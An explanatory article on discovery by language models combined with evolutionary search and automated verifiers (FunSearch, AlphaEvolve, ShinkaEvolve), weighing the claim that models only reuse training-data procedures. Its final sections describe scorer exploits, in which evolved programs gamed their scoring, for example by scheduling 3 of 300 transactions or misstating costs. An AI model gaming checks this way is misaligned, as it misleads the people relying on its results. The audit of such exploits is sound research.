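# Discovery by language models combined with search and automated verifiers

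## The claim that language models only apply methods from their training data

In a search loop, a language model repeatedly proposes a solution to a problem, a program called the verifier checks it, and the result shapes the next prompt. The proposed solution, or candidate, may be a program, a mathematical construction or a proof. Some verifiers run the candidate and return a numerical score for how good it is. Others are proof checkers, such as Lean, which accept a formal proof only if every step follows. The design descends from genetic programming, a much older family of methods that alter programs at random and keep the better ones. The blog post *The boring truth about AlphaEvolve* half-seriously describes AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 system, as merely genetic programming with a language model writing the alterations. AlphaEvolve can change arbitrary blocks of code, whereas its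 predecessor, FunSearch, evolved Python functions. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) traces this development and the open-source systems that followed. AlphaProof Nexus, more recent still, runs the loop on formal proofs with Lean as the verifier.

Search loops have found algorithms, bounds and theorems that nobody knew before. For example, in Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, AlphaEvolve improved the known limit on how closely an efficient algorithm can approximate MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between groups. Several prominent researchers nonetheless hold that a language model only applies what it learned from its training data. If they are right, a model cannot discover much, and perhaps cannot be very dangerous. Judging this view requires a rough idea of how a language model works.

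A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. During pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, developers feed it huge amounts of text and code and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To produce text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Newer "reasoning models", beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, go through further stages meant to teach step-by-step reasoning (*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, 2026). In some of those stages, the model practises on problems and learns from its own successful attempts, so its training data is no longer limited to what people wrote.

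A procedure is a general method for solving a kind of problem, such as a formula, a proof technique, or a coding pattern. For example, the rule (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) is a procedure for finding the slope of the line through any two points with different x-coordinates. Applying it to (1, 2) and (3, 8) gives a slope of 3, which is a result.

### The argument and its versions

The sceptic's limit is the claim that a language model can only apply procedures found in its training data, and that this bounds what it can discover and how dangerous it can be. Its defenders rarely set it out in steps, but it needs something like these:

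1. A language model gets its procedures from its training data.
2. When it solves a problem it applies those procedures, and it does not invent others.
3. Important discoveries require procedures that are not in the training data.
4. So a language model cannot make important discoveries.
5. An AI system is a serious danger only if it can make important discoveries, such as a new weapon or a new kind of attack.
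6. So language models pose limited risk.

Experiments can provide evidence about steps 1 and 2. Step 3 is a doubtful claim about how discovery works, because much published mathematics applies a known technique to a problem on which nobody had tried it. Step 5 is also doubtful, because known methods of attack can do a lot of harm if a machine applies them cheaply and often.

People who say that language models only apply methods from their training data may mean quite different things. In the retrieval version of the claim, a model can only return results that were in its training data. One correct result that did not exist before the model produced it is enough to refute this version.

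In the recombination version of the claim, language models can reach new results, but only by combining known procedures. Refuting it would take a result whose method specialists cannot trace back to known parts. Specialists can trace most human work this way, so the claim may well be true and still rule out very little. To make it more informative, a defender has to say in advance which combinations the models cannot produce.

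The risk version of the claim, which is the one that matters for safety, is that any novelty in a model's output is too small to make the model dangerous. A serious hazard that competent people would not have produced without the model, such as an attack on widely used software, would be evidence against this version. The method would not have to be new, so the risk version could be false even if the recombination version is true.

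### Tracing answers back to the training data

Much of the evidence on steps 1 and 2 comes from *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024). Researchers usually test whether a model has learned something general by asking it questions that were not in its training data. Nobody can be sure that a question is absent from trillions of tokens of training text, so the team instead started with an answer and looked for the documents that had made the model more likely to give it.

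The study used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) from their shared pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions came from three simple mathematical tasks: two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, and solving linear equations.

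For every pairing of a document with an answer, the team estimated an influence score, roughly the change in the answer's log-probability that the document accounts for. The exact method would be to delete the document, retrain the model and compare. Nobody can afford that 5 million times over, so they used an approximation from robust statistics:

influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the trained parameters, L(x, θ) is the model's prediction error on document x, and f is a measure computed from the answer's probability. Each gradient (∇) gives the direction in which training on a text changes the parameters. H, a matrix of second derivatives, corrects for the uneven curvature of the training error. A document gets a high score when training on it changes the parameters in a way that makes the answer more likely.

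The team searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01%, for the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, but for only 7.4% and 0% of the reasoning questions. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the team did find the answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample, in documents that ranked lower.

Documents that explained how to compute a slope, in a formula or in code, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One was a short JavaScript function containing the slope formula. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others to a similar degree, whatever numbers the questions used. Most factual questions showed no such pattern.

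Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models' approach to reasoning is "unlike retrieval", which for school mathematics is strong evidence against the retrieval version of the claim. Their results leave open whether models are limited to procedures found in their training data. If the documents that matter are the ones containing the procedure, a model that never saw such documents would seem to have nothing to apply, but the experiment did not test this because no question called for a procedure missing from the training data. The team deliberately picked tasks on which the models already got at least 80% right, and explanations of slopes are all over the web.

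The measurement also has weaknesses. It covered only a sample of the pretraining data and could have missed rare documents that were decisive. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly did not show the same correlations. They did not analyze the data from later fine-tuning.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence scores by training small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that carry a given fact or grammatical pattern, then checking whether the scores pointed to those sentences. On average they did, but loosely. For facts learned from Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both halves of the fact (Paris and France, say), while 66% mentioned just one. A high score therefore means that a document is relevant in some way,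 but concluding that the model used a procedure from it requires other evidence. The contrast between factual and reasoning questions is probably more reliable, since Ruis and colleagues measured both with the same method.

*Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) points out that repeating the exercise on current frontier models is hard, because their training data are opaque and retraining them costs too much. Some researchers have instead invented procedures and taught them to newer models. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B on the source code of made-up functions, without showing it any examples of the functions being run. With the right sequence of training stages, the model could then work out the functions' outputs, though not always reliably, and one piece of code could replace up to 100 worked examples. The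 model had limited ability to chain functions it had learned separately. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) presents evidence that coding models represent what a program does separately from the programming language it is written in. Models fine-tuned on invented algorithms only in Python could transfer them to other languages.

These experiments fit step 1 well and make retrieval seem an even worse description of what models do. Neither shows a model devising a procedure by itself, because people had already written all the procedures involved. Reasoning models also still benefit from being given procedures. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026), access to 32 million short procedures, taken from earlier worked solutions, raised scores by an average of 19.5% across six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. The gain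 would presumably be smaller if the models could readily come up with the methods they lacked.

### What the sceptics themselves hold

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, comes closest to the risk version of the claim. TechSpot reported that he called the idea that AI will become smart enough to threaten humanity "complete B.S." In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he describes today's language models as useful but a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence, and says they lack an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, deep reasoning and planning. He told an audience at Brown University (2026) that the remedy is a "world model" that predicts the results of an action. His argument is about human-level intelligence, so it leaves open how much damage a system well short of that level could do.

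François Chollet devised the ARC puzzles, in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. His view was at first close to the retrieval version of the claim. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, compared a language model to a database of small programs, with the prompt as the query. One example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. Models of the time could solve it for shifts that are common online but failed on unusual ones. Chollet accepted that limited storage forces a model to build new programs from parts of old ones, and so to generalise a little.

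Chollet's remedy was discrete program search, which tries combinations of basic operations until one fits the examples. Because the number of combinations grows exponentially with program length, he proposed using a neural network to guide the search. AlphaEvolve uses a similar approach.

Chollet's view has since shifted. When OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first ARC set in December 2024, Chollet credited it with a "novel task adaptation ability" new to that family of models (quoted in Willison, 2024). In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) make the narrower claim that AI reasoning is "constrained to knowledge coverage". They regard automation as reliable where pretraining covers a field and the task gives a verifiable signal, and they count some new scientific results among its early products. They still place machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting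 innovation "firmly within the realm of science fiction". This position is roughly the recombination version of the claim, and it already includes a verifier.

The third ARC test, ARC-AGI-3, has the solver play small games without being told the rules or the goal. When the test launched in March 2026, people scored 100% and frontier models 0.26%, according to ARC Prize (2026), which runs the test. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry only its own notes from one step to the next, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). This refutes the 2024 claim that a model fails at the slightest novelty. It has less bearing on whether models can produce paradigm-shifting innovation, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

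Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, made the verifier part of the sceptical position early on. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that models do "approximate retrieval" of plans. Their best evidence is Blocks World, a puzzle about stacking blocks into a target arrangement. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 instances. When the experimenters replaced the names of actions and objects with misleading ones, leaving the logic untouched, it solved none. (Reasoning models are a different matter. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that their internal representations of the renamed actions adapt to the puzzle as the reasoning goes on, which is hard to square with lookup.)

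Kambhampati and colleagues still see a role for language models in planning. In their LLM-Modulo framework, the model generates a candidate plan, external critics test it, and a controller uses the problems they find to write the next prompt. With a sound plan checker as the critic, the success rate in Blocks World rose to 82% within 15 rounds. They describe FunSearch as a similar approach.

Step 4 of the argument is about a model working alone, so a limit on the model is compatible with discovery by a system that includes it. Two of the best-known sceptics have proposed such systems themselves. A model that finds the right answer once in ten thousand tries is of little use alone, but very useful with a verifier that can recognise that answer. The surrounding software can matter a great deal. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues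 left the models' parameters unchanged and had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, though the higher figure includes second runs, at greater effort, of the games that had gone badly.

However, a verifier cannot supply a solution that the model never proposes. In LLM-Modulo, the critics guarantee that an accepted plan is correct according to their model of the task, but finding one depends on the language model's guesses. The same loop solved only about 10% of the Blocks World puzzles with misleading names, for which the models of 2024 proposed few plausible plans.

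## How a language model and a scoring program search together

In LLM-Modulo, critics report what is wrong with each plan until a plan passes. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve instead use a scoring program that gives every valid candidate a number. A candidate that falls well short of the goal can still score higher than the others, and the system can build on it.

One example is the problem of packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper that introduced the system, gives 2.634 as the previous best known sum, which AlphaEvolve raised to 2.6358. A five-by-five grid of circles with radius 0.1 has a sum of 2.5, and a small 26th circle in the gap between four of them adds about 0.041. A person can work out this arrangement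 by hand, so the difficulty is in gaining the remaining 0.09 or so.

A packing is a list of 26 triples (x, y, r), giving the centre and radius of each circle. A scoring program for it could be as short as this:

```
score(circles):
    if there are not exactly 26 circles: return 0
    for each circle (x, y, r):
        unless 0 < r <= min(x, y, 1-x, 1-y): return 0    # inside the square
    for each pair of circles i, j:
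        unless distance(i, j) >= r_i + r_j: return 0     # no overlap
    return the sum of all r
```

Scoring takes a fraction of a second because there are only 325 pairs to check. The person who writes the scoring program also has to decide how much rounding error to allow, and a careless choice can lead to scorer exploits, which are candidates that score well without doing the task.

### One turn of the loop

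A person supplies a description of the task, a starting program and the scoring program. The starting program can be very crude, but getting all of this right may take a while. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which looked at how experts work with AlphaEvolve, they spent many months refining their specifications as they discovered constraints they had not stated. The system then does the following:

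```
archive = [starting program, with its score]
until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = pick programs from the archive
    prompt = task description + examples + parent, with their scores
    edit   = the language model's answer to the prompt
    child  = parent with the edit applied
    result = run child and score its output
    if the output is valid: add child and result to the archive
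return the best program in the archive
```

Suppose the archive contains a program that sets out the circles in staggered rows and scores 2.32. (The candidate here is the program, and the packing is its output.) The system picks this program as the parent, adds a few other programs as examples, and asks the model for an improvement. A useful edit might look like this:

```
find:
    return centres, largest_radii(centres)

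replace with:
    start = join(centres, largest_radii(centres))
    best  = minimize(minus_sum_of_radii, start, method="SLSQP",
                     constraints=[inside_square, no_overlap])
    return split(best)
```

The old program places the centres, makes the circles as large as will fit, and stops. The new one passes that arrangement to SLSQP, a standard numerical optimiser, which adjusts all the centres and radii together to increase the sum of the radii while respecting the constraints. The system runs the new program and discards it if the code crashes or the circles overlap. Otherwise, the system scores the 26 circles and stores the program with its score. The program may then appear in a later prompt, as a parent or as an example.

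The model's parameters don't change during a run of FunSearch or AlphaEvolve. Everything the system has found out about the problem is in the archive and can affect the model only through the prompt.

### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch. A person writes most of the program, called the skeleton, and the model writes one small function inside it. The paper's main example is the cap set problem. In eight dimensions, where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, there are 6,561 points, and the goal is to choose as many as possible with no three in a line. The skeleton starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. The model writes only the function that assigns the priorities, which at first gives every point the same value. A similar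 skeleton for the circles could place them one at a time, each as large as will fit, while the model writes the rule for choosing the next spot.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that a fixed skeleton improved results because the model could concentrate on the critical part, even though the skeleton rules out many programs. Without a skeleton, the model also has to reproduce routine code, and any mistake there ruins the whole program.

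The prompt contains two earlier versions of the function, named `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, with the worse one first. It ends with the first line of `priority_v2`, and the model writes the rest. This format suits a model trained to continue text, because the likely continuation of a series of improving versions is presumably another improvement. Two examples worked better than one, and each further example helped less.

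The team used Codey, a fast Google model trained on a lot of code but not fine-tuned on these problems, and took on the order of a million samples. Success still often depended on luck, and only 4 of 140 runs found the record cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed parts of FunSearch one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The test problem was to find a complete "admissible set", an object from which mathematicians can build large cap sets. They report that the full system succeeded in two of five runs, and a version with only one example in each prompt succeeded in one. Versions without the skeleton, without evolution, or with a single population instead of several never succeeded. Five runs are too few to rank the versions by successes alone, but the full system also found the largest sets on average. Removing the skeleton or evolution reduced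 the average size the most.

The team also replaced the language model with random changes to the code, as in older genetic programming. The complete set has 3,003 elements, and after more than 50 million programs the random version was still at least 240 elements short. It also needed a lot of manual tuning, because the team had to list the allowed operations by hand. Still, it did better than they expected, which they attributed to the skeleton and the evolution. The rest of the system can therefore make some progress without a language model, but much less than with one.

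### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve can edit whole files. The user puts markers around the blocks of code that may change. These blocks can total hundreds of lines in any programming language, whereas FunSearch was limited to 10 to 20 lines of Python. On the circle problem, AlphaEvolve can therefore change the overall strategy as well as the rule for placing the next circle. The model usually answers with find-and-replace edits like the one above, though it can rewrite short programs completely.

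FunSearch's prompts contained little besides earlier functions, while AlphaEvolve's can also include instructions, equations, relevant papers, and the scores and output of earlier programs. AlphaEvolve can also ask the model to suggest better instructions for future prompts, and it evolves these suggestions in a separate archive.

Novikov and colleagues used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate most of the ideas and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to supply occasional better ones. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and compared a cheap model with an expensive one. The expensive model cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. On an easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still cost much less, and it beat the published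 bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it could not find the most elaborate constructions. Runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheap ones. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that cheap models add variety, even though their ideas are worse on average.

AlphaEvolve can also use several scores at once. For example, a user who cares only about packing 26 circles could also score the program on packing 32. Novikov and colleagues found that extra scores often improved results on the one the user cared about. They suggest this may be because programs that excel in different ways tend to have different structures, which gives the model more varied examples.

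AlphaEvolve can test new programs on small or easy cases first and run the full test only on the promising ones. This saves little computation on circle packing, where checking a result takes almost none, but it matters more when scoring a candidate means training a neural network. FunSearch needed scoring to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor, whereas AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate because it needs thousands of samples, not millions.

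### The AlphaEvolve ablations

An ablation removes part of a system to see how much worse the system does. Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on two problems. The first is to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications. The second, the kissing number problem, is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping.

| Part removed | What the system did instead | Problems |
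|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the same starting program every time | Both |
| Context | Left background on the problem out of the prompt | Both |
| Evolved instructions | Did without the model's suggestions for better prompts | Matrix multiplication |
| Whole-file editing | Evolved only the loss function, which measures the error | Matrix multiplication |
| Mix of models | Used a single small model | Matrix multiplication |

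The full system beat every reduced version, and the team concluded that each part made a significant difference. The curves are averages over three runs and all the problem sizes they tried.

The version without evolution is the most relevant to the sceptic's limit. It is a form of independent sampling, because the model starts from the same program each time and is never given the results of earlier attempts. It did worse than the full system with the same compute budget, so feedback helped on these problems. However, AlphaEvolve had set records on both of them, and testing a system on its successes probably overestimates how much the search adds in general. Removing one part at a time also doesn't show whether improving one part could compensate for another. For example, a much stronger model might need less evolution.

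### Why the archive needs variety

The simplest way to choose a parent is hill climbing, which always takes the best program. It tends to get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score even though a very different program would do better. Once a program places its rows of circles well, for example, moving any one row may only lower the score. The first attempt at a better strategy may also score lower than the row-based program, and a system that kept only its best program would discard that attempt.

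FunSearch divides its archive into islands, separate populations that each begin with a copy of the starting program. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs have the lowest scores. It then restarts each of them with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

Within an island, FunSearch groups together programs that have the same scores on all the test inputs. It then picks a group at random, with a preference for higher scores:

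P(group i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the group's overall score and T is a "temperature". The best group is nearly always chosen when the temperature is low, but all groups have a similar chance when it is high. FunSearch lowers the temperature gradually as the island fills up and then resets it, so the search alternates between trying many kinds of program and concentrating on the best. Within the chosen group, shorter programs are more likely to be selected.

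AlphaEvolve combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates into a grid by type and keeps the best one in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of traits that can define the types. If the grid sorts by length, a short program for placing circles competes only with other short programs, so it can stay in the archive and keep appearing in prompts even when a long program scores much better.

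### Evolving an object, a builder or a searcher

On the circle problem, the system could evolve the packing itself, a program that builds a packing, or a program that searches for one.

The packing is just 78 numbers. A language model is a poor tool for adjusting them, because an ordinary program could move a circle slightly and recalculate the score millions of times for the price of one call to the model.

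A builder is a program that constructs the object directly, for instance by placing circles in rings or rows. FunSearch searches for programs of this kind. A few lines of code can describe a very large object if it is regular enough. One of FunSearch's admissible sets, for example, has 237,984 elements. Many different programs can build the same object, which gives the search more ways to find it. People can also read the code, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed an unexpected symmetry in one of the programs, restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, and got better results.

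Programs that build solutions can also work for problems of any size. In what Georgiev and colleagues call "generalizer mode", AlphaEvolve scores each program on many sizes at once to look for a pattern that works at every size. They describe this as harder than searching at one size, but it produced some of their most exciting results.

Builders have the disadvantage of being biased towards regular objects. Fewer than 1% of the complete admissible sets of one type are symmetric, yet all three FunSearch runs that found a complete set found a symmetric one, though Romera-Paredes and colleagues had not asked for symmetry. This bias helps when the best solutions are regular. Novikov and colleagues suspect that searchers work better when the best solutions are irregular, as the best arrangement of 26 circles may be.

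A searcher has a fixed time, perhaps 100 or 1,000 seconds, to find the best object it can, and it is scored on that object. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of trials, each needing little compute. Usually, each new searcher also receives the best object found so far and has to improve on it. This favours searchers that make big changes early in the run and searchers that fine-tune later. Several different searchers, one after another, often contribute to the final record.

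Searchers are usually harder to understand than builders, although people can still study the objects they find. Searchers also make it harder to tell how much of a discovery is due to the language model. With the SLSQP edit above, for example, the model only has to write a few lines, and a numerical method developed long before language models does the rest of the work.

### OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve

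Google DeepMind did not release AlphaEvolve's code with the white paper, but others soon built open versions. Asankhaya Sharma announced one, *OpenEvolve* (2025), within days of the white paper. It follows AlphaEvolve's design closely. Users can choose models from different companies and set how strongly the search favours the best programs.

Sharma tested it on the 26 circles. The starting program put one circle in the middle and the others in rings around it, for a sum of about 1.87. By generation 10 the system had found a hexagonal arrangement that scored 2.18, and by generation 100 it had switched to staggered rows, for 2.32. These programs all built an arrangement directly, and none matched the simple grid's 2.541. The system then found a program that used the SLSQP optimizer, and the final sum was 2.634. *OpenEvolve* describes this as matching AlphaEvolve's 2.635 to within 0.04%, but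 differences that small matter this close to the limit, because 2.634 is also, to three decimal places, the old record that AlphaEvolve had beaten.

The language model may not deserve all the credit for the breakthrough. Sharma split the run into two phases, with the second meant to get past a plateau. For that phase, Sharma enlarged the population, added an island, and made the search favour the best programs less strongly. Sharma also changed the prompt to suggest optimisation techniques, though the model still had to choose a suitable one and write working code for it.

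Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, set out to get results from far fewer samples. They work at the company Sakana AI, and their system beat AlphaEvolve's packing after testing only 150 programs. One of its distinctive features is the way it chooses parents. The chance of picking program i is proportional to

wᵢ = σ(λ(Fᵢ − F_median)) × 1/(1 + Nᵢ)

where Fᵢ is the program's score, Nᵢ is the number of offspring it already has, λ sets how much the score matters, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A program with the median score and no offspring has a weight of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If a top program has a first factor of 0.9 but already has eight offspring, its weight is 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. The system is then five times as likely to try the mediocre program that it has not yet explored.

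ShinkaEvolve's other distinctive feature is a filter for near-duplicates. Before running a new program, the system turns the code into a list of numbers that represents its content and compares this list with those of the programs already on the same island. If the similarity is above a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different, and the system rejects the program if it isn't.

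Lange and colleagues tested these choices on circle packing. Results improved quickly and then plateaued when the best program was always the parent, but kept improving with the weighted choice. Always going back to the starting program, without feedback, was the worst of the three. The duplicate filter helped a lot, mostly because of the similarity threshold, and the language model's judgement added little. ShinkaEvolve also learns during a run which of several models produce the biggest improvements, and uses those more often. Lange and colleagues describe the advantage over an even mix as slight in one place and significant in another, so it is probably modest.

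We can't tell from the figure of 150 programs how much better ShinkaEvolve's design is than AlphaEvolve's, because the two systems used different sets of models and the figure doesn't include how much computing each program does. ShinkaEvolve also still produced too little variety on some tasks. When the team started it from strong existing solutions to ten programming contests, it improved them by about 2.3% on average and often stayed close to the starting solution.

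ShinkaEvolve's winning program for the circles starts with a spiral, with some circles at the corners and edges of the square. It refines the arrangement with SLSQP and also uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to escape a local optimum. The packing is evidence against the retrieval version of the sceptic's limit, but it is what we would expect under the recombination version, because these techniques are all well known.

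## Checking candidates by running them, and how scores are gamed

Anyone can check ShinkaEvolve's packing of 26 circles by running the short scoring program on it, regardless of how ShinkaEvolve found it. If the packing passes, its sum of radii is a lower bound on the best possible sum, but the check doesn't show whether a better packing exists. Georgiev and colleagues accordingly describe AlphaEvolve as a tool for finding examples with good properties, not for proving limits that hold for every possible example.

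Many other scoring programs take measurements. Suppose the candidate is a scheduler, a program that decides the order in which a database processes its transactions, and the scoring program times it on 20 workloads. A good score shows that the scheduler was fast on those 20 workloads on that machine, but it may be slow on other workloads or handle them incorrectly.

Something similar happened with a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that works for every n, but scored the programs only on values of n that were perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for perfect squares, but the one they tested on other values of n was only sometimes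 optimal.

Testing more sizes doesn't always help. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve built sets of numbers with unusually few distinct sums and products. In arithmetic modulo primes of around a billion, these sets slightly beat the growth rate of the best known construction. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the sets still being fairly small and would become negligible as the sets grew.

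### When the check is sometimes wrong

The effect of an imperfect check is easy to work out. Suppose a share p of all candidates is right. Right candidates pass the check with chance t, and wrong ones pass with chance f. Out of N candidates, about Npt right ones and N(1 − p)f wrong ones pass, so the share of accepted candidates that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of candidates, N, cancels out. With p = 0.001, t = 1 and f = 0.001, a thousand candidates yield about one right answer and one wrong answer that passes, and a million yield about a thousand of each. The table gives the share for other values, again with t = 1.

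| Chance that a wrong candidate passes (f) | Share right if p = 0.001 | Share right if p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 91% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The check therefore has to pass wrong answers much less often than the model finds right ones, which is hard in discovery because right answers are rare. A check that wrongly passes one candidate in a thousand might be good enough for routine programming, but if the model finds the right answer once in ten thousand tries, about ten out of eleven accepted answers are wrong.

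Rejecting right answers usually matters less than accepting wrong ones. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that checks for mathematics benchmarks often recognise only some valid answers, which makes t smaller than 1. If f is zero, lowering t from 1 to 0.5 only doubles the number of samples needed.

Suppose a system stops at the first candidate that passes. Its chance of ending up with a right answer within N attempts is

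(pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s = pt + (1 − p)f

With p and f both at 0.001 and t = 1, this is about 1% after 10 attempts, nearly the same as with a perfect check. After 10,000 attempts it is 50%, compared with almost 100% for a perfect check. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses the same set-up and finds that the success rate is close to that of a perfect check when the budget is small, but stops rising when the budget is large. A team that tries its scoring program on a few dozen candidates may therefore not notice the problem.

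Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument earlier and tested it on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests for both cover few cases, but extended versions cover many more. The team sampled at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them on the extended ones. One solution was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

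A larger share of the weaker models' passing solutions were wrong. For several of these models, the share of correct solutions was so low that even unlimited sampling could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well. But part of the effect follows from the formula, because a lower p reduces the share of correct solutions even when f stays the same.

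They also looked at what happens when a wrong answer does harm. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one loses 4, accepting an answer raises the expected score only when the chance that it is right is above 80%. With this penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even ignoring the cost of computing. Further attempts lowered the expected score because the easy tasks were already solved, and on the hard ones a solution that passed the tests was more likely to be wrong. So although the share of passing solutions that are right is constant for a single problem, it can fall across a mixture of problems as sampling continues. Most of the wrong solutions that passed came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

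### An audit of five scoring tasks

A search loop usually returns the highest-scoring candidate rather than the first one that passes, which makes exploits more dangerous. If one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit that outscores every honest program, then the best of 8,000 independent candidates has a 55% chance of being an exploit.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, checked how often this happens. The paper mainly compares how many tokens search and independent sampling use, and a fair comparison required that the winning programs did the task. The team ran three search methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks with the model GPT-5 mini. Each method had 40 runs of 200 candidates per task. Where the logs did not show whether the leading programs did the task, the team ran them again and counted how much of it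 they did.

One task was to schedule 300 transactions for the highest throughput. AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as high as the best program from independent sampling, but it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. The scoring program never counted how many were scheduled, and a nearly empty schedule presumably finishes very quickly. When Oved and colleagues credited only schedules that included every transaction, AdaEvolve's ratio to independent sampling fell to 1.02. OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02, while EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winning programs had scheduled every transaction.

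Cloudcast, a task about sending data to many places through a cloud network as cheaply as possible, had a less obvious flaw. The scoring program calculated a plan's price from network data that the plan itself supplied, so a plan could deliver all the data and be charged a fraction of the true cost. Counting deliveries doesn't catch this, and running the plan again gives the same false price. Oved and colleagues found the flaw by comparing the plan's network with the real one. This check lowered EvoX's advantage from 1.08 to 1.05.

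| Task | What the scoring program accepted | Runs whose best program did this | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 | Advantage fell from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that misstated their price | 2 of 113 | Advantage fell from 1.08 to 1.05 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that sent no data | 2 of 113 | Almost none, as neither plan ever led |
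| PRISM (serving a language model) | Servers that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | None, as a filter had already excluded them |
| Circle packing | No invalid results | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn (placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is large) | No invalid results | 0 of 120 | None |

The two geometry tasks had no exploits because their scoring programs check the object itself. In the Heilbronn task, for example, the program rejects any answer with a point outside the permitted region.

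Only three scheduling runs ended with the exploit, but in the worst of them the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates got the same score. We should expect this from a system that chooses parents by score. Under FunSearch's rule, if the best group without the exploit scores 1, the exploit scores 5 and the temperature is 1, the system is exp(5 − 1), or about 55, times as likely to choose the exploit as that group. The model then receives the exploit as the program to improve, and most edits will preserve whatever earns the high score. Separate islands give limited protection, because an exploit can spread whenever the system restarts the weak ones. An exploit can't spread this way under independent sampling, because one sample never appears in the prompt for the next.

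The formula for imperfect checks assumes that f stays constant, but in a search loop f can rise during the run, because each exploit that enters the archive makes similar ones more likely.

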